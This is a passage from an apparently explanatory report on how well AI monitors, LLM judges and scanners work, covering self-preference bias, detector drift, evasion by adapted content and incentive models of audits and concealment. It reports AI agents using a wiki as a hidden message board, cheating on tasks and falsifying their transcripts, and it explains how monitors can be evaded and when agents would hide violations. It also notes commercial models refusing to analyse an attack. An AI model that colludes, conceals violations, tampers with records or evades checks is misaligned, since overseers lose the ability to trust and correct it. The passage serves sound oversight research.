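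Doctors had not finished ranking the answers, so the study can't show which judges were closer to the truth. Other work suggests that some apparent self-preference is really uncertainty. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that could not answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. So they compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose another model's wrong answers. In one reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of its vote, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant.

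Where self-preference is real, writing style seems to be one cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged choices of story constraints, which don't show the author's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists when judges follow written criteria, and is stronger when they recognise their own output. Hiding the author's name is therefore a weak safeguard. In the medical study, revealing the names changed the average gap by less than a tenth of a place.

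Where an action appears in a conversation also affects how a model judges it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) presented models with the same action either as their own earlier turn or as material from a user in a new conversation. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's hidden instructions. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, so a test on fixed examples from other sources would miss much of it. Starting a new conversation for each review is an easy way to avoid most of this effect, but it doesn't remove a preference for familiar style.

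None of these studies shows that self-preference caused the charitable readings in the Hugging Face investigation. Most of the agents under review ran on a different OpenAI model, and an analyst from another company might adopt an agent's viewpoint just as easily after reading millions of words of its reasoning. To find out, someone would have to give the same transcripts to analysts from several companies and compare their accounts with a careful human reading.

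### A test against a human investigation

*How good are slop-vestigators?* comes close to such a comparison. It uses the public logs of a different incident, in which OpenAI agents used an obscure German wiki as a message board. The benchmark is based on 38 findings from a report that human investigators had already published. Twelve models received the logs and had up to two hours to produce their own reports. Covering the findings counted for 70% of the score, and the quality of the summary for 30%.

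Claude Opus 5 had the best average, at 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6%, up from 29% when it had only ten minutes. These scores only approximate sensitivity, partly because a model gets no credit for a true finding that the human investigators missed. A language model did the grading. Its scores were within 0.1 of the test makers' own on 26 of 30 findings, but the makers had seen its scores first. The test also supplied a fixed set of logs, whereas the investigators in the Hugging Face case had to notice that the data was incomplete and partly falsified, which may be harder.

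OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace the wiki agents to an AI company. They were still reluctant after the makers replaced the names in the logs so that the agents seemed to come from Anthropic. The makers found no significant sign of loyalty to a particular company, and put the chance that the models were covering up at about 5%. But the agents' writing style was unchanged, so the test could easily miss self-preference if it depends mainly on style.

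### What the remedies can achieve

Using an analyst from another company should reduce any bias that comes from recognising a related model's style, but it does much less to reduce ordinary mistakes that models share. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller open one. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. A weaker analyst is therefore more useful for flagging claims for a human to check than for outvoting a stronger one.

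Other companies' models may also refuse the work. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected every request in the wiki test, and Claude Opus 5 handed over to an older model partway through most of its longer runs. According to Simon Willison's weblog, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its own systems, it first tried commercial models, which blocked the work.

Tracing claims to the raw evidence catches invented facts and misleading summaries, whichever model wrote them. Greenblatt says the team checked the most important claims by hand as well as it could and asked the analysts to set out their evidence clearly. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it gives no error rate for the other claims. Checking a random sample of them would estimate that error rate. It would not show what the analysts had left out, though, and a claim that matches a falsified transcript would still pass.

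Planted cases can be used to measure omissions here too. If investigators added 30 constructed episodes to a copy of the transcripts and the analysts reported 24, the analysts' sensitivity to such episodes would be 80%, with an interval from 63% to 90%. Giving the same copy to two analysts would show whether they miss the same episodes. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for a similar purpose.

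The copy also needs harmless episodes that look suspicious, to expose analysts that flag too much. *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports that Gemini 3.1 flagged nearly everything in a test on nine research projects and sabotaged versions of them. Planting episodes would have suited the Hugging Face investigation, because the team could have tested its searches for deception and falsified records before relying on them. But a deceptive analyst could report every planted episode it recognised and leave out real ones, so the test would catch careless analysts more reliably than deceptive ones.

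## Detector versions, changing targets and drift

An error rate describes one version of a detector on one set of items at one time. The detector, the items and the mix of cases that reach the detector can all change afterwards. All three changes are forms of drift, but they make different results out of date.

### What can change after a test

A detector changes when its operator edits its rules, prompt or threshold, or when a supplier replaces the model behind it. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, built a classifier to detect coding-agent work that ended without a test or other check after the last edit. They ran four versions of it on records of the same 45 working sessions, and the share of work classified as unverified ranged from 25.1% to 42.1%.

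A scan of an item doesn't cover text that its author adds later. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) traced the histories of 3,159 agent skills in 856 code repositories. Most revisions changed a rule or procedure, and 60% of the revised skills ended up longer.

The mix of cases can change even if the detector and the existing items stay the same. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a timestamped collection of attempts to get around AI models' safety rules, gives three reasons: ordinary users ask for different things as they get used to the models, attackers discover new techniques, and the techniques that work spread online.

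The ClawHub registry shows how quickly drift can undermine a rule. Xiong and Zhang found that 63% of the skills listed in June were created in March and April. They also tested whether simple features of a skill were associated with its staying in the registry. In the March data, skills that stayed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in the June data they tended to have more. A rule that used the March pattern to predict which skills would stay would have been wrong three months later.

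### Two explanations for a rising flag rate

Suppose the detector from the first section flags 125 of 1,000 new skills in May and 170 of 1,000 in June. At least two things could explain the increase.

| | Harmful skills | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 100 | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| June, if more skills are harmful | 160 | 128 | 42 | 170 |
| June, if an update doubles the false-positive rate | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 |

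The flag rate is 17% whether the registry has an influx of harmful skills or a worse detector.

An operator who kept copies of the May skills can run the June detector on them. If it now flags 170 of the May skills, the detector has changed. If it flags the same 125, the cause lies in the June skills. More of them may be harmful, but an unchanged detector can also raise more false alarms on a different mix of harmless skills, for instance if many of the new ones are security tools. People have to label some of the June skills to find out.

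### What pinning preserves and what it costs

Version pinning means keeping a detector fixed at one stated version. This makes its results comparable from month to month, because if the flag rate changes by more than chance would explain, the items must have changed. However, a pinned detector can't be updated to catch new kinds of harm.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, measured this weakness on a guardrail sold by the Chinese security company Sangfor. It is a small model that screens messages to and from AI applications. Between April and June 2026, its operators found new threats getting past it, and the paper examines six of them. Some disguised familiar requests, for example by rewriting them in classical Chinese, while others made new kinds of requests, such as for help with gambling. On these six, the version released on 30 March had F1 scores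 between 21.6 and 84.1 out of 100. Each updated version scored above 96 on the threat that had prompted the update.

The team chose these threats because they were getting past the guardrail, so the low scores don't describe its performance on all traffic. They do show that a guardrail can score well on an old benchmark and poorly on current threats. The March version scored 93.7 on the public benchmark S-Eval but 21.6 on misinformation about territorial claims.

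An outdated detector can also raise more false alarms. The March version caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests. For role-play requests, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

Sangfor releases an update only if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Sangfor compares each version only with the one before it, so a loss of 4 points at each of six releases would pass every time and add up to 24. That didn't happen here, as the score on classical Chinese was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth.

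Frequent updates protect users, but they mean that flag rates from different months aren't directly comparable, since April's rate comes from one version of the detector and June's from another. To measure the effect of each update, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same items. If the old version flags 12.5% of a batch and the new one flags 17%, the 4.5-point difference is due entirely to the detector. The operator can also keep running one fixed version on a small sample to track the trend, while the newest version does the blocking.

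### When a new judge replaces an old one

Many detectors are LLM judges, and their operators often assume that a newer model will be a better or stricter version of the old one. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, using 348 machine-learning research proposals based on conference submissions. They replaced three judges with later models from the same families, changing nothing else. They set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed. The results below come from 220 or 300 of the others.

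| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Pairs of proposals with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so it had almost stopped distinguishing between them. A team that looked only at the average score would have missed this and concluded that the judge had become somewhat lenient.

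The 59% figure includes run-to-run variation, because even an unchanged judge gives different scores when it repeats the task. Beyond that variation, the new version added 14 percentage points of turnover in the selected proposals for Mistral, 12 for Qwen and 35 for Gemma. Most of Mistral's turnover therefore came from differences between runs, including arbitrary choices among tied proposals.

### Origin, direction and resolution

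Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score with the formula

score = g(w · z + b).

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of a proposal on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight on each criterion, b is a constant, and g converts the result to the reported scale. A new version of the judge can change any of these.

A change in b shifts every score by the same amount. If every proposal scores half a point higher, the ranking stays the same, and the team can subtract half a point from each score or raise its cut-off to match. The Qwen replacement mainly changed b.

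Changing the weights w can change the order in which the judge ranks proposals. Suppose proposal A gets 9 for soundness and 5 for novelty, while B gets 6 and 9. With a weight of 0.7 on soundness and 0.3 on novelty, A scores 7.8 and B scores 6.9. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A scores 6.6 and B scores 7.8. Because the two proposals have swapped places, no conversion table that preserves the order of the old scores can produce the new ones. The team has to either rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old judge.

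Zhang and Yang put the Gemma replacement in this category. The new judge was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, but a stretched scale could produce that pattern without changing the order. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree (1 means they are identical), gives better evidence. It was 0.51 between the two Gemma versions, compared with at least 0.68 when either version repeated its own scoring.

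If g becomes nearly flat, as happened with Mistral, the scale loses resolution. Recalibration can't help, because a single repeated score contains almost no information. The model was still reading the proposals, since it wrote a specific explanation for each one and, when asked to list defects, found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. It failed only at turning its assessments into numbers. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the same judge could still distinguish good from bad in a separate test on code reviews. A validation therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and task.

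Before a new judge goes live, Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 scoring calls on anchors and three checks:

1. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates sound from flawed anchors, do not use it.
2. If the old and new rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version do, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. If more than 10% of the anchors move across the cut-off, recalibrate.

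They settled on these limits after seeing much of their data, then tested them on a later change of model, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, 12.5% of the proposals moved across the cut-off, enough to require recalibration under the rule. On the larger set, 33% did, and recalibration reduced this to 19%. The anchors correctly showed that recalibration was needed but understated the size of the problem, perhaps because clearly sound and clearly flawed proposals are less likely to lie near a cut-off.

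### Anchors that show whether the judge has moved

A check before deployment can't help if a supplier updates the judge without notice. A team might then see its product's average score fall and not know whether the product or the judge is responsible. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two by having the judge rescore anchors continually. The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of anchors. The team records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels.
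2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor for every five ordinary items.
3. A program compares each new gap with the recorded average, separately for each quality that the judge scores, such as correctness.
4. A sequential test raises an anchor alarm if the gaps have moved further than chance would explain.
5. Another sequential test raises a product alarm if the scores of ordinary items fall. If the product alarm is the only one, the team concludes that the product has changed. If the anchor alarm comes earlier, or within a set number of items afterwards, the team concludes that the judge has changed.

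The set number of items in the last step is called the guard window. The method works because the anchors and their human labels never change and the product does not affect them, so a lasting shift in their scores can come only from the judge, including its prompt and settings.

### How the sequential test works

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be run once. A monitor repeats the test after every new score, and each repeat is another chance of a false alarm. Li ran such a test continually on recent anchor scores. On the main dataset, it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

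The sequential test avoids this by treating the scores as a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets that the judge has become more lenient, but must choose each stake before seeing the next score. With a stake of 1, a rescaled gap 0.1 above the recorded average multiplies the money by 1.1, and a gap 0.1 below multiplies it by 0.9. If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses balance on average, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 coins, however long the game lasts. If every gap were 0.1 above the average, the gambler would reach 100 coins after 49 scores.

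In Li's main experiment, the judge scored five qualities. For each quality, one gambler bet on higher scores and another on lower scores. An alarm sounds when any of the ten gamblers reaches 100 coins, so the chance of ever raising a false anchor alarm is at most 10%, even if the team checks after every score.

### What the anchors detected

Li tested the method on existing ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and there were 60 runs per condition. The main set-up used 200 anchors.

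One change was a real replacement of the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test detected the replacement in all 60 runs on chatbot answers, after a median of about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on summaries, after a median of about 555. When the judge had not changed, the test raised a false anchor alarm in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, it detected the replacement in 4 of 60 runs.

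In Li's tests, the method never attributed the effect of this replacement to the product. This was an easy test because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm responds only to falling scores. A stricter scoring prompt, which lowers scores, was a harder test. With a guard window of 300 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in none of 120 on summaries. With a window of 50 items, the errors rose to 29 and 5.

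These errors happen when the product alarm sounds long before the anchor alarm. Rescoring anchors more often makes the anchor alarm sound sooner but costs more, while a longer window makes the team wait longer before it can blame the product. The main set-up cost about 64% as much as running the stronger judge on every item.

The method has three limits. If the judge and the product change together, it reports only the change in the judge, so the team must re-establish the judge's baseline before it can look for a fault in the product. Because the method pools all topics, a change confined to one topic is hard to detect. The human labels can also become outdated if the team's idea of a good answer changes.

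Li's experiments measured average quality, so a safety monitor would need a different mix of anchors. Suppose a new version's sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% and its false-positive rate stays the same. The overall flag rate on the anchors falls by only 2 percentage points if 10% of them are harmful, but by 10 points if half are. The operator should therefore include many harmful anchors and track their results separately from those of the harmless ones.

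Stable scores on anchor cases also don't show that a judge is still good enough. A pinned detector will keep giving old anchors much the same scores while missing new threats, as Sangfor's March version did. Finding those misses requires labeling recent cases.

### Servers that change under the same name

The items that scanners inspect can change even faster than the detectors. In the census of the public MCP registry, Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one.

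| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the description, software packages or remote address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| Made at least one silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Moved the remote address to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

A silent change keeps the same identifiers but alters a meaning or destination. Most of the silent changes in the census were probably harmless, because it counts every rewritten description as silent, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. Moving to a different host is more serious. A user's application keeps calling the server by the same name, but its requests, which may contain private data, now go to another machine, and the protocol doesn't notify the user.

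Kraishan thinks most of the 370 moves were routine and does not claim that any were malicious. But neither the registry nor the user's application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The 4.2% may also understate how often servers with remote addresses move, since only 35.9% of the version records list one.

Among servers that changed, the median time from publication to the first change was less than a day. Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity flag from the census scanner, whose false alarms an earlier section covered. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and high-severity flags are both signs of careless maintenance, so an operator could use frequent silent changes to decide which servers to inspect first.

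The census can't show the most important kind of change, a change in what a server's tools do, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. None of the 72,606 version records contained them.

### Why a scan result must name a version

A clean scan of version 1.2 is no evidence about version 1.3, so a useful scan result identifies both the item and the detector. It should include the item's version number and a cryptographic hash of its files, because an author can alter files without changing the number. It should also include the versions of the detector's software, model, prompt and rules, the threshold, the date, and a list of anything the scanner couldn't read. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries show the scanner version, the item version, and whether the result came from a metadata check, an automated scan or a person.

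Anyone who wants to test a new detector on old items needs saved copies of them, because a hash can confirm that two files are the same but can't restore a lost one. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public repository that held ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible, and they could continue only because they had saved a copy.

Users can also pin items. Kraishan recommends that applications record a server's host and package hashes when the user first installs it, then warn the user if either changes. This only partly protects users of a remote server, because the operator can change the program without changing the host. Pinning can also leave users with an old version that has known security flaws.

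*Agent Skill Security* (2026) proposes treating every update as a new submission. The registry would check the new version's origin, dependencies, permissions and meaning before letting it replace the old one. In the MCP census, the registry would have had to check 37,160 updates in about eleven months, or roughly 110 a day. Software could handle that easily, but a scanner with a 5% false-positive rate would raise five or six false alarms a day if nearly all the updates were harmless.

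### Weekly relabelling

Netflix uses LLM judges to check short AI-written explanations of why it recommends a film or series. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitors these judges. Each week, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations, and the majority label counts as correct. The sample includes explanations that the judge approved, sent back for revision or rejected, and gives extra weight to newer titles.

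The team scores the judge and each human rater against the majority label. It raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters score 95%, 90% and 85%, the alert threshold is 80%. In a week with harder cases, the raters disagree more and the threshold falls, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that people also find difficult. The team repeats the comparison on new titles only, where changes in the catalogue should appear first.

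A careless rater also lowers the limit. If the third rater scored 75% instead of 85%, the limit would drop to about 66%. The 300 labeled explanations may also include few bad ones. If only 30 were bad, a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so one week's sample could easily miss a 10-point fall.

During a five-week trial the judges never fell below the limit. That is reassuring about the judges, but it doesn't show whether the alert would catch a real decline. Reading the explanations also revealed problems that the scores had missed, such as explanations that met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, Kong and colleagues revise the written guidelines, so labels made under the old ones may no longer be right.

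### A repair cycle tested on simulated drift

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to reduce labeling by collecting labels only after an alarm. They attach a probe to a safety classifier. The probe uses the classifier's internal activity to estimate the chance that each decision is wrong, and reverses those that seem likely to be wrong. A sustained rise in the number of likely errors sets off an alarm, without any new labels.

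After an alarm, the team labels 300 recent items, uses them to update the probe, and tests the updated probe on another 300. The update passes if sensitivity is no more than 5 points lower than before the drift and the false-positive rate is no more than 5 points higher. If it fails, the team can add labels and try again, up to four attempts in all. If every attempt fails, the team retrains the classifier itself.

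Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift by adding harmful and harmless items from a category that the probe had not seen in training. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The cycle passed its own test in 79 of the 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels.

The updated probe had higher sensitivity than the old one in only 44 of the 79, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. In the other 35, the old probe may already have been close enough to the standard. The measured sensitivity also had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5-point tolerance, so some of the results were due to chance.

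The alarm would suit common problems better than rare ones. In a separate test it detected all ten categories every time, but only after the new category had grown to a median of 11.5% of the traffic. By then, about 420 items from that category had arrived. Misbehaviour that appears in one transcript in a thousand would probably never set it off. The alarm also gave a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift.

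After each repair, the system treats the new mix of traffic as normal. In two longer simulations where several categories appeared one after another, a later category set off no alarm, so the team would have collected no labels and learned nothing about the damage. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that drift in real use remains untested.

Weekly relabelling can find problems that no alarm was designed to detect, but it requires just as many labels when nothing has changed. Relabelling only after an alarm requires fewer labels in quiet periods but misses any drift that doesn't affect the alarm's signal. An operator can combine the two by labelling a small random sample on a schedule and a larger one after an alarm.

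### When to revalidate

The right response depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| The detector's model, prompt, rules or threshold | Test the new version on anchors and recent labelled cases before it goes live, and run both versions on the same items |
| An inspected item | Scan the new version, and keep the old result attached to the old version |
| The mix of cases | Label a random sample of recent cases, both flagged and unflagged |
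| The written definition of harm | Relabel the anchors and the test set |

An operator notices most changes to its own detector and can detect a changed file from its hash. The mix of cases changes gradually, so the operator needs a rule for when to test again. One approach is to assume the worst about cases that have appeared since the last test. If the detector misses all of the new harmful cases, and harmful cases are equally common among old and new ones, then

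current sensitivity = measured sensitivity × (1 − share of new cases).

To keep the loss within a chosen limit, the operator should revalidate when

share of new cases = tolerated loss / measured sensitivity.

If the measured sensitivity is 80% and the tolerated loss is 10 percentage points, that share is 12.5%. ClawHub had 33,399 skills in March and grew by about 350 a day until June. At that rate, new skills would make up 12.5% of the registry in about two weeks, or sooner if edited skills count as new. In a registry that grew by 1% a month, reaching that share would take about a year.

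The assumption is pessimistic, since a detector will usually catch some of the new cases. But the operator should test sooner if new skills are more likely to be harmful than old ones, or if authors are deliberately adapting to the scanner.

If the detector hasn't changed, the operator can concentrate the new labels on new and edited items, because the earlier error rates still apply to the rest. The operator needs about 110 harmful new items to have an 80% chance of noticing that sensitivity on the new items has fallen from 80% to 70%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 10% of the new items are harmful, the operator would need to label about 1,100 new items chosen at random to find that many.

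## When the audited party adapts to the detector

A detector's error rates can go out of date even if nobody tries to evade it. But people who write harmful skills can target the cases a scanner misses if they know how it works or can test skills against it. The scanner may then catch a far smaller share of their skills than tests on past cases suggest. Researchers who tested deployed skill scanners in 2026 found that skill writers could evade them.

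### Why sensitivity on past cases is too optimistic

A sensitivity of 80% is an average over the harmful items in a test set, and most of the people who wrote those items probably gave little thought to the detector. Someone trying to evade it needs only one version that passes. If each version independently has a 20% chance of passing, a person who writes five has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. The detector would stop only about a third of such people, even though it still flags 80% of the versions.

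An author who can run the scanner privately will publish only a version that passes, so the scanner's sensitivity to that author's published skills is close to zero. Suppose such authors wrote half of the 100 harmful skills in the first section's example. The scanner would catch 40 instead of 80, and its total flags, including the same 45 false alarms, would fall from 125 to 85. An operator who watched only the flag rate might think the registry had become safer.

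*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the problem with a "detection frontier", which gives the lowest chance of detection at which an agent could reach each score. Suppose three ways of cheating earn the same score, and a monitor catches them 95%, 80% and 10% of the time. If past agents split evenly between the first two methods, a test on their transcripts gives a sensitivity of about 88%. An agent that wants to avoid detection will use the third, which the monitor catches 10% of the time.

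### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A product can also adapt by behaving differently during a test. Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the standard laboratory test and fully engaged the emissions controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. The laboratory measurements were accurate, so repeating the test would have produced the same good results.

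The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, and West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road with portable equipment. The council's researchers weren't looking for fraud; they expected the American cars to be fairly clean, because US limits were stricter than European ones, and hoped the results would help improve European diesels. They didn't need access to the software, because they could drive the cars under ordinary conditions and compare the readings with a published limit. Further work uncovered the software, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. In 2016, the European Union added on-road measurement to its approval process for new car models.

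### What the theory of manipulation-proof auditing proves

Computer scientists have studied a related trick, in which a company changes its product after the audit. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a regulator that wants to know whether a company's model treats two groups alike, for example when it approves loans. The paper measures this by demographic parity, the share of one group that the model approves minus the share of the other.

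The regulator can send cases to the company's model and see its answers, but can't look inside it. After the audit, the company may switch to another model, provided the new one gives the same answers to the cases already sent, since the regulator could send them again. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate is within a chosen margin of the true value for every model the company could switch to.

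Random sampling can fail this requirement. Suppose one group has 200 applicants, and the regulator asks about 100 of them at random and finds that the model approves 50. The estimate of 50% may be accurate that day. But if the company's models are flexible enough to give any answers for the other 100, the company can later approve any number of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

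The regulator can do better if it knows what kind of model the company uses. For instance, it may know that the company approves everyone whose credit score exceeds a fixed cut-off. If the model approves an applicant with a score of 600 and rejects one with 590, the regulator can work out the decision for everyone except applicants with scores between those two. Yan and Zhang describe how to choose questions so that the regulator asks as few as possible in the worst case. Their method is impractical for large problems, so they also provide a faster randomised one.

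Their guarantee assumes that the regulator knows the family of models and the population of applicants, and that the company answers honestly during the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show how much depends on the family of models. If the company's models can fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The range of demographic parity that remains possible after the audit is

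range = 2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried).

Demographic parity lies between −1 and 1, so a regulator left with a range of 2 has learned nothing about it. Querying 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.1 would require querying 95%. In experiments on three datasets, Godinot and colleagues found that more flexible models left a wider range. They argue that regulators need more than the ability to query a model and see its answers.

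In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that the audited company answers honestly. In their scenario, the company recognises the regulator's questions and answers them with a different model from the one its customers use, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and ran differently during them. The regulator defends itself by comparing the answers with what it already knows about the task. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the company has the same knowledge, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible.

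A private set of labelled cases limits what the company can hide, because every altered answer might contradict a label. Suppose the company's real model disagrees with 8% of the labels and the regulator tolerates up to 10%. If every altered answer creates a new disagreement, the company can alter only about 2% of its answers before the regulator objects. The check would therefore catch a company that needs to alter 15% of its answers to look fair, but miss one that needs to alter only 1%. The regulator has to set the tolerance high enough that honest companies pass.

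*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other proposed defences, such as hiding the audit questions among many other questions and replacing them with cryptographic proofs of fairness. However, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if a model can exactly reproduce the behaviour of a less capable one, no evaluator can distinguish the two from behaviour alone. Harder test questions don't help, because the model can answer those as the weaker model would too.

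These proofs mostly concern models that sort people or cases into two classes. An AI agent is closer to Godinot and colleagues' unrestricted case, because how it behaves in audited tasks does not firmly limit how it behaves in others.

### When more audits lead to more concealment

The theory of manipulation-proof auditing asks what a company could get away with. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, ask when an AI agent would have an incentive to try. In their economic model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and also decides how much to conceal the unauthorised one. The agent's provider chooses how often to audit and how large a penalty the agent's objective attaches to a detected violation. In a simple version, the agent's payoff from a violation, compared with the authorised action, is

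payoff = gain − cost of concealment − (audit rate × chance that an audit finds the violation × penalty).

Each agent picks the level of concealment with the highest payoff, and violates if that payoff is above zero. Suppose the penalty is 50, and an audit finds 90% of unconcealed violations. Concealment reduces the agent's payoff by 4 and lowers that share to 30%. Of 300 agents, 100 would gain 3 from a violation, 100 would gain 6 and 100 would gain 12.

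| Audit rate | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a concealed violation | Agents that violate | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 200, openly | 18 (9%) |
| 20% | 9 | 7 | 100, with concealment | 6 (6%) |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 100, with concealment | 12 (12%) |
| 60% | 27 | 13 | none | none |

Doubling the audit rate from 10% to 20% deters the agents that would gain 6, which halves the number of violations. The agents that would gain 12 still violate, but they now find it worthwhile to conceal their violations, and the share of violations that audits catch falls from 9% to 6%. A provider that counted only the caught violations would see them drop from 18 to 6 and might conclude that misconduct had fallen by two-thirds.

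Gans and Holden prove that stronger auditing deters some violations but leads agents who still violate to conceal more, so the catch rate can fall. Each remaining violator can also do more harm to outsiders.

To deter an agent completely, the provider has to make every level of concealment unprofitable. The audit rate this requires is the largest value, across those levels, of

(gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit finds the violation × penalty).

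For the agents that would gain 12, this is (12 − 4) / (0.30 × 50), or 53%. With a penalty of 1,000, it would be 2.7%. A person's wealth limits the size of a fine, but the provider of an AI agent writes the agent's training objective and can include a much larger penalty. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a larger nominal penalty may not change how the agent ranks its options.

Parts of this result also appear in other models. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which analyses the attack on Hugging Face, concludes that a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which an applicant can either fake a report or make a real improvement at a cost of 0.6. Faking costs 0.3 when the chance of detection is 5%, so the applicant fakes. At 40% it costs 1.0,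 so the applicant improves instead. The applicant in this example has no way to make a fake harder to detect.

The main weakness of all this work is that nobody has measured whether deployed agents respond to audits in this way. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, points out that Gans and Holden's result is a theoretical prediction. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives the best audit policies for several settings but leaves open the case of noisy or partial checks, where automated auditors would most need theory.

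### Records that the audited party can't alter

Large penalties work in Gans and Holden's model only if some evidence survives concealment. If an agent in the example could gain 12 by cheating and lose only 4 by erasing all the evidence, it would come out 8 ahead whatever the audit rate or penalty. The provider could raise the loss from erasing evidence above 12, for example by storing records where the agent has no access. It could also give the agent a credit of 9 for stopping and reporting that it can't do the task properly, which is more than the 8 it would net by cheating.

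Gans and Holden apply this reasoning to the Hugging Face attack. Some agents falsified their transcripts, but the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering that investigators observed. The failures were in the penalty and the timing. Agents expected disqualification at worst, and so would lose only the credit for the task. OpenAI's models had never solved most of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board, so agents who stopped honestly would have earned no credit either. OpenAI had also settled on the scoring program in advance, so agents could benefit from finding out how it worked.

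*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades records by who could have altered them. An agent can falsify its own account. A log that the provider controls is protected from the agent but not from the provider. If outside witnesses hold a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, they can detect later changes by either. Guarding against records that were false from the start requires producing them inside a verified computing environment. Even an unalterable record may cover only part of what happened.

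*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) kept records of every action where the agents could not reach them. It showed that an evaluation relying on the agents' own reports would have missed most of the cheating, although one model, Kimi K3, disclosed every violation.

### Unpredictable manual checks

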